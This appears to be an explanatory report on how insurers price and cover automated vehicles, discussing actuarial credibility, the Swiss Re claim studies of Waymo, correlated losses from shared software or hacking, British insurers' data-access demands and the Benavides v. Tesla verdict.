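Insurers look largely at the driver to tell good risks from bad. Age, past crashes and speeding tickets predict claims because a person's habits last from one year to the next. Once software drives, those facts no longer help predict claims. With the same software, a car brakes the same way for a 19-year-old passenger with two speeding tickets as for a retired bus driver. The risk depends instead on the software version, the sensors, the city and the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). For a private car that drives itself only on some roads, the insurer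 needs facts about both the driver and the system, plus a reliable record of which was driving when.

The cost of a claim may also change. A bumper full of sensors is expensive to replace, and an injured person may sue a large company instead of a driver with little money. If there were a tenth as many claims but each cost ten times as much, the price would still be 5 cents a mile. NAMIC, a trade body for US mutual insurers, therefore wants credible data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before insurers rate automated miles differently, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). Crash-rate studies mostly provide data on frequency.

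### A billion miles of claims

Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, call a group's record credible to the extent that they base its price on that record instead of on a wider average. A common standard for full credibility is a 90% chance that the number of claims falls within 5% of its expected value. If claims are rare and independent, a count that averages n typically varies by √n, and 90% of results lie within 1.645√n of the average. Setting that equal to 5% of n gives:

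n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

At one injury claim per million miles, a fleet would need to drive 1.08 billion miles to meet the standard, about four times as far as Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026. That standard covers only how often claims occur. Claim costs vary a great deal, so an insurer would need even more claims to trust the whole price.

A smaller record is given partial weight, often the square root of n/1,082, where n is the number of claims. With 271 claims, the actuary would base half the price on the fleet's own record. But a new software release may change the risk, so a cautious actuary could restart the count. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so a release that stays in service for one quarter would have about 50 claims, which gives its record a weight of 21%.

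In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) calculated such weights by another standard method, using 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. A city's weight is w/(w + K), where w is the distance driven there. K increases with the chance variation in results within a city and decreases as the real differences between cities grow. Jang's results imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city's record gets 50% of the weight at that distance and 90% only after about 500 million miles.

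| City | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's own rate is the highest, but it is based on few miles, so the method moves it most of the way to the overall average of 5.59. The differences between cities are probably smaller than they appear in the table, because Jang divided the miles according to each city's share of Waymo's total up to December 2025. Phoenix had 40% of that total but, by Waymo's later figures, only about a quarter of the miles added in the following six months.

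Jang's forecasts for hypothetical launches in Miami, Boston and Denver warrant more caution. Their central estimates are 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, about a fifth or less of the average in the four existing cities. The printed formula for the forecasts omits the effect of the software version, which multiplies the crash rate by about six for the version that nearly all the cars ran. An insurer who used the forecasts unadjusted would charge far too little.

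Jang gives two caveats that affect what insurers need from developers. The crash reports distinguish only three software versions, and about 99% of the reports carry the same version label, so an outsider cannot price the risk of a single release. Most reported crashes also never become liability claims. Waymo's cars have more than ten reported crashes for each claim, so an insurer needs data on the claims themselves.

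### The Swiss Re studies

Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), has twice compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers. The human baseline in the first study came from more than 600,000 claims across 125 billion miles, matched to Waymo's service areas by ZIP code, according to Insurance Journal (2023). In 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than the baseline and no injury claims.

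The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because human drivers would have had only about four injury claims over that distance. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports a larger follow-up study covering 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It added a second baseline of recent car models with modern driver assistance.

| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Reduction against all human drivers (95% interval) | Reduction against drivers of recent models (95% interval) |
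|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% (77–95%) | 86% (73–94%) |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% (71–99%) | 90% (64–99%) |

The intervals are calculated from the claim counts and don't account for any error in the baselines. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* notes that one baseline figure in the first study could be wrong, the estimate of how far the insured humans drove each year. But the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the result much. If people drove 25% further than Swiss Re assumed, their claim rate would be a fifth lower, and a reduction of 92% would become 90%.

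A more serious reservation is that Waymo supplied the claims and that its employees, including Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance, co-wrote both studies. An unrelated insurer with access to the claim files could repeat the count, which would be stronger evidence than another study by the same partners.

At the rate in the larger study, Waymo would need almost 14 billion miles to accumulate the 1,082 injury claims required for full credibility. Safer fleets take longer to reach that number, so the standard is a poor test of whether a fleet can be insured. An insurer can instead base its price on the upper limit of Waymo's injury claim rate, about 0.29 claims per million miles. At $50,000 each, those claims would cost 1.4 cents a mile, compared with 5 cents for human drivers. The calculation fails if driverless claims turn out to cost several times as much, and the published reductions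 are in the number of claims, not the cost of each one.

### When one fault strikes many cars

Insurance works because separate losses average out. If 10,000 cars each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim, the insurer expects 100 claims costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total usually stays within about $2 million of that, and this variation is a smaller percentage of the total for a larger fleet.

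Shared software can break this pattern. If the same fleet also has a 1% chance each year of a defect or attack that makes 1,000 cars crash at once, the average annual cost rises only from $10 million to $11 million, but the insurer owes an extra $100 million in the year it happens. Adding cars that run the same software doesn't help, because a fleet twice as large would have twice as many crashes in such an event.

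Defects are easier for insurers to deal with than attacks. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 reached thousands of cars, but the fault mattered only when a car met a stopped school bus. An operator who watches its fleet closely can withdraw a bad release after the first few incidents. An attacker, however, can strike every car in the same minute, so evidence about security and how quickly the operator can stop its fleet may matter more to an insurer than a more precise crash rate.

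Insurers normally buy reinsurance against disasters, which pays once the losses from one event pass a threshold. British insurers worry about whether reinsurers would count a hacking attack as one event or many. If hackers crash 200 cars at a cost of £100,000 each, the losses total £20 million. If the threshold is £5 million per event, a reinsurer that counts the attack as one event pays £15 million. If it counts the crashes as 200 separate events, none reaches the threshold and the insurer pays everything. Thatcham Research and ABI's *Insurer Requirements for Automated Vehicles* (2024) warns that this could threaten an insurer's solvency. Insurers and reinsurers could settle the question in advance with a contract term that counts all crashes caused by the same malicious code as one event.

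The same document describes a gap in compensation for victims. In Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people hit by uninsured drivers, but the 2018 law on automated vehicles makes no provision for uninsured automated vehicles, including those involved in cyber attacks or terrorism.

### What British insurers asked for

Thatcham Research (the British motor insurers' research centre) and the Association of British Insurers (ABI) made four main demands in their 2024 response to the bill that became the Automated Vehicles Act.

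| Demand | What the insurers want |
|---|---|
| Safety first | Clear limits on what the car can do, and users who understand their role |
| Visibility | A record of authorised features and software versions, down to the individual vehicle |
| Data access | Prompt crash data showing who was driving and what the car decided |
| Cybersecurity | Systems that detect and limit attacks throughout the car's life |

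The insurers want developers to verify safety goals for each automated feature under ISO 26262, hold certified compliance with the security standard ISO/SAE 21434, and use the warning symbols in ISO 2575. They don't name ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, so a developer could comply with all three standards and still have a detector that misses people in fog. The insurers also ask the government to state how far automated cars must improve on the current rate of incidents. Such a target would address these failures, but only if people could agree on the figure and measure it.

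The insurers are more precise about crash data. They want cars to record at least 30 seconds before a collision and 15 seconds after it, and also whenever an emergency system intervenes. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the woman less than six seconds before impact, so 30 seconds would have been ample. Recording for 15 seconds afterward would probably have captured the Cruise car in San Francisco dragging a pedestrian after the initial collision. The insurers also want data from cars that were indirectly involved, such as one that swerved and made somebody else crash.

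These requests come from an industry that benefits from cheap access to evidence. But the document ties them to duties that British law already places on insurers, which makes the request for data hard to dismiss.

### Paying first and recovering later

When an automated car in Britain hits a cyclist while driving itself, its insurer has to compensate her, and she doesn't have to prove that the car's neural network misread the scene. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as another driver or the manufacturer, as Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* explains. The person in the driving seat can also claim if the system was in control, so the insurer may have to compensate someone who would previously have been the driver at fault.

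This protects victims, but the insurer then needs evidence that the manufacturer holds. If an insurer pays £500,000 and has an 80% chance of recovering it, the expected cost is £100,000. If it can't get the evidence and the chance falls to 30%, the expected cost is £350,000. Premiums would have to be higher in the second case, even though the car was equally safe.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, recommended a legal duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims. They also proposed keeping the data for 39 months, to cover the three years in which an injured person can normally sue and three more months to retrieve and process the data. The 2024 Act allows the government to write the duty into authorisations and operators' licences, but doesn't impose it directly. Ministers accepted the idea in principle and asked for evidence on it until March 2026.

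In April, Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Insurance Times (2026) that insurers "may" obtain the data under the law but that nobody had to provide it. He said handling claims was "not going to work" as things stood. An insurer might ask after the operator had deleted the recording, or receive a file that only the operator's engineers could read. The full authorisation scheme is still not in effect in December 2026, so insurers cannot yet use the main legal route to compulsory access.

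Until then, insurers can use their contracts to ask for data. This is practical with a fleet operator, who controls the recordings and wants cover. It works less well for a private car, because the owner doesn't control what data the manufacturer keeps.

### A third of the blame for Tesla

American courts have begun to divide responsibility between drivers and manufacturers. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys with its Autopilot assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

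Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, but in August 2025 a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks that sum into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two amounts must already be Tesla's share of the compensation, because they and the punitive damages add up to the total it has to pay. The full compensation would then be about $129 million, with two-thirds attributed to the driver.

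The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or else cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That cap, applied to Tesla's share, would reduce the total to about $170 million. The victims' side replied that jurors had enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

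If the verdict stands, it shows that a manufacturer can owe a large sum even when a human was supposed to be watching the road. A driverless taxi has no human driver to take the other two-thirds of the blame, so more of it would probably fall on the developer or operator. But one jury's percentages are a weak guide to other cases, and this jury also heard how Tesla had presented its system to drivers. A company with the same software might do better in court if it had described its system accurately.

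When a manufacturer pays part of a claim, the driver's insurer may gain, but the manufacturer's liability insurer stands to lose. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body for insurers, supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*.

### Who already sells cover, and on what evidence

In the United States, 38 states have rules on liability cover for automated vehicles. The minimum ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Companies in those states must show that they can pay, but a company could meet this requirement with a car that performs badly. The minimums are also small compared with a serious verdict. California's would cover about 2% of what Tesla owes in *Benavides*.

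California also accepts a bond or proof of self-insurance, in which the company sets aside its own money for claims. A developer with a rich owner can self-insure without having to show an underwriter or any other outsider evidence that its detector works. Self-insurance still gives the company a strong reason to avoid crashes, because it pays for them. The incentive is weaker for a small company, which can go bankrupt before paying a large judgment.

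In September 2026 Waymo announced a European partnership with an outside insurer, Allianz Partners, covering motor fleet insurance, general and product liability, claims handling and safety research (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). The work begins in Germany, and PYMNTS reports that the cover will include the launches in London and Munich. Allianz therefore committed before Waymo had any commercial driverless record in Europe. That same year, Thatcham's engineer called British claims handling unworkable without compulsory data access, so a private agreement may be enough where the law does not require that access.

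In Cash.Online's *Autonome Robotaxis*, Gode says Waymo brings a proven US safety record and commercial experience to the partnership. Allianz's accident researchers will study claims and model risks with Waymo, and the two companies plan joint publications once they have enough operating data. This suggests that Allianz relied heavily on Waymo's American record and a promise of future data. Allianz may also have read the safety case, but neither company has published the evidence Allianz relied on, the price or the limits of the cover.

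In January 2026, the US insurer Lemonade introduced a policy that cuts the price per mile by about half whenever Tesla's Full Self-Driving is engaged, though the driver still has to supervise. Lemonade (2026) justified the discount by "what the data shows". According to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*, Lemonade's Shai Wininger said the discount reflected safer driving by people using the system, and that no money had passed between Lemonade and Tesla.

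Lemonade's pay-per-mile customers also pay a fixed base rate, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026), so they save less than half of their whole bill. With an illustrative base of $40 a month and 6 cents a mile, 1,000 miles would normally cost $100. An owner who used the system for half of those miles would pay $85, a saving of 15%. Tesla's own insurance offers a 10% discount to owners who use the system for at least half their miles, according to InsideEVs, so the two companies may disagree less about the risk than their headline discounts suggest.

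A discount can be correct even if the software did not make driving safer. People may use the software mainly for easy miles, such as on a clear motorway in daylight, that would have produced few claims anyway. The discount remains largely sound for pricing as long as that pattern continues, but it does not prove that the software improves safety, and it is an even less reliable guide to driving without supervision.

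| Cover | What visibly supports it | Role of assurance evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance by a developer | The company's balance sheet | None needed for the cover itself |
| Waymo's European fleet policy | Its US record and shared operating data | Undisclosed |
| Lemonade's discount for supervised Tesla miles | Driving data | None visible |

Insurers can therefore sometimes cover these cars without an accepted assurance method. They can change the price each year, limit what they will pay and pass part of the risk to reinsurers, so they can start with weaker evidence than a regulator needs for an approval that may last for years. Assurance evidence probably matters most when past claims are least useful for judging risk, as with a new software release or an attack on the whole fleet. It would also matter to a start-up with no claims record and no wealthy owner, which has little to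 show an underwriter except its safety case. None of the deals described here shows how much a safety case would help such a company get insurance.
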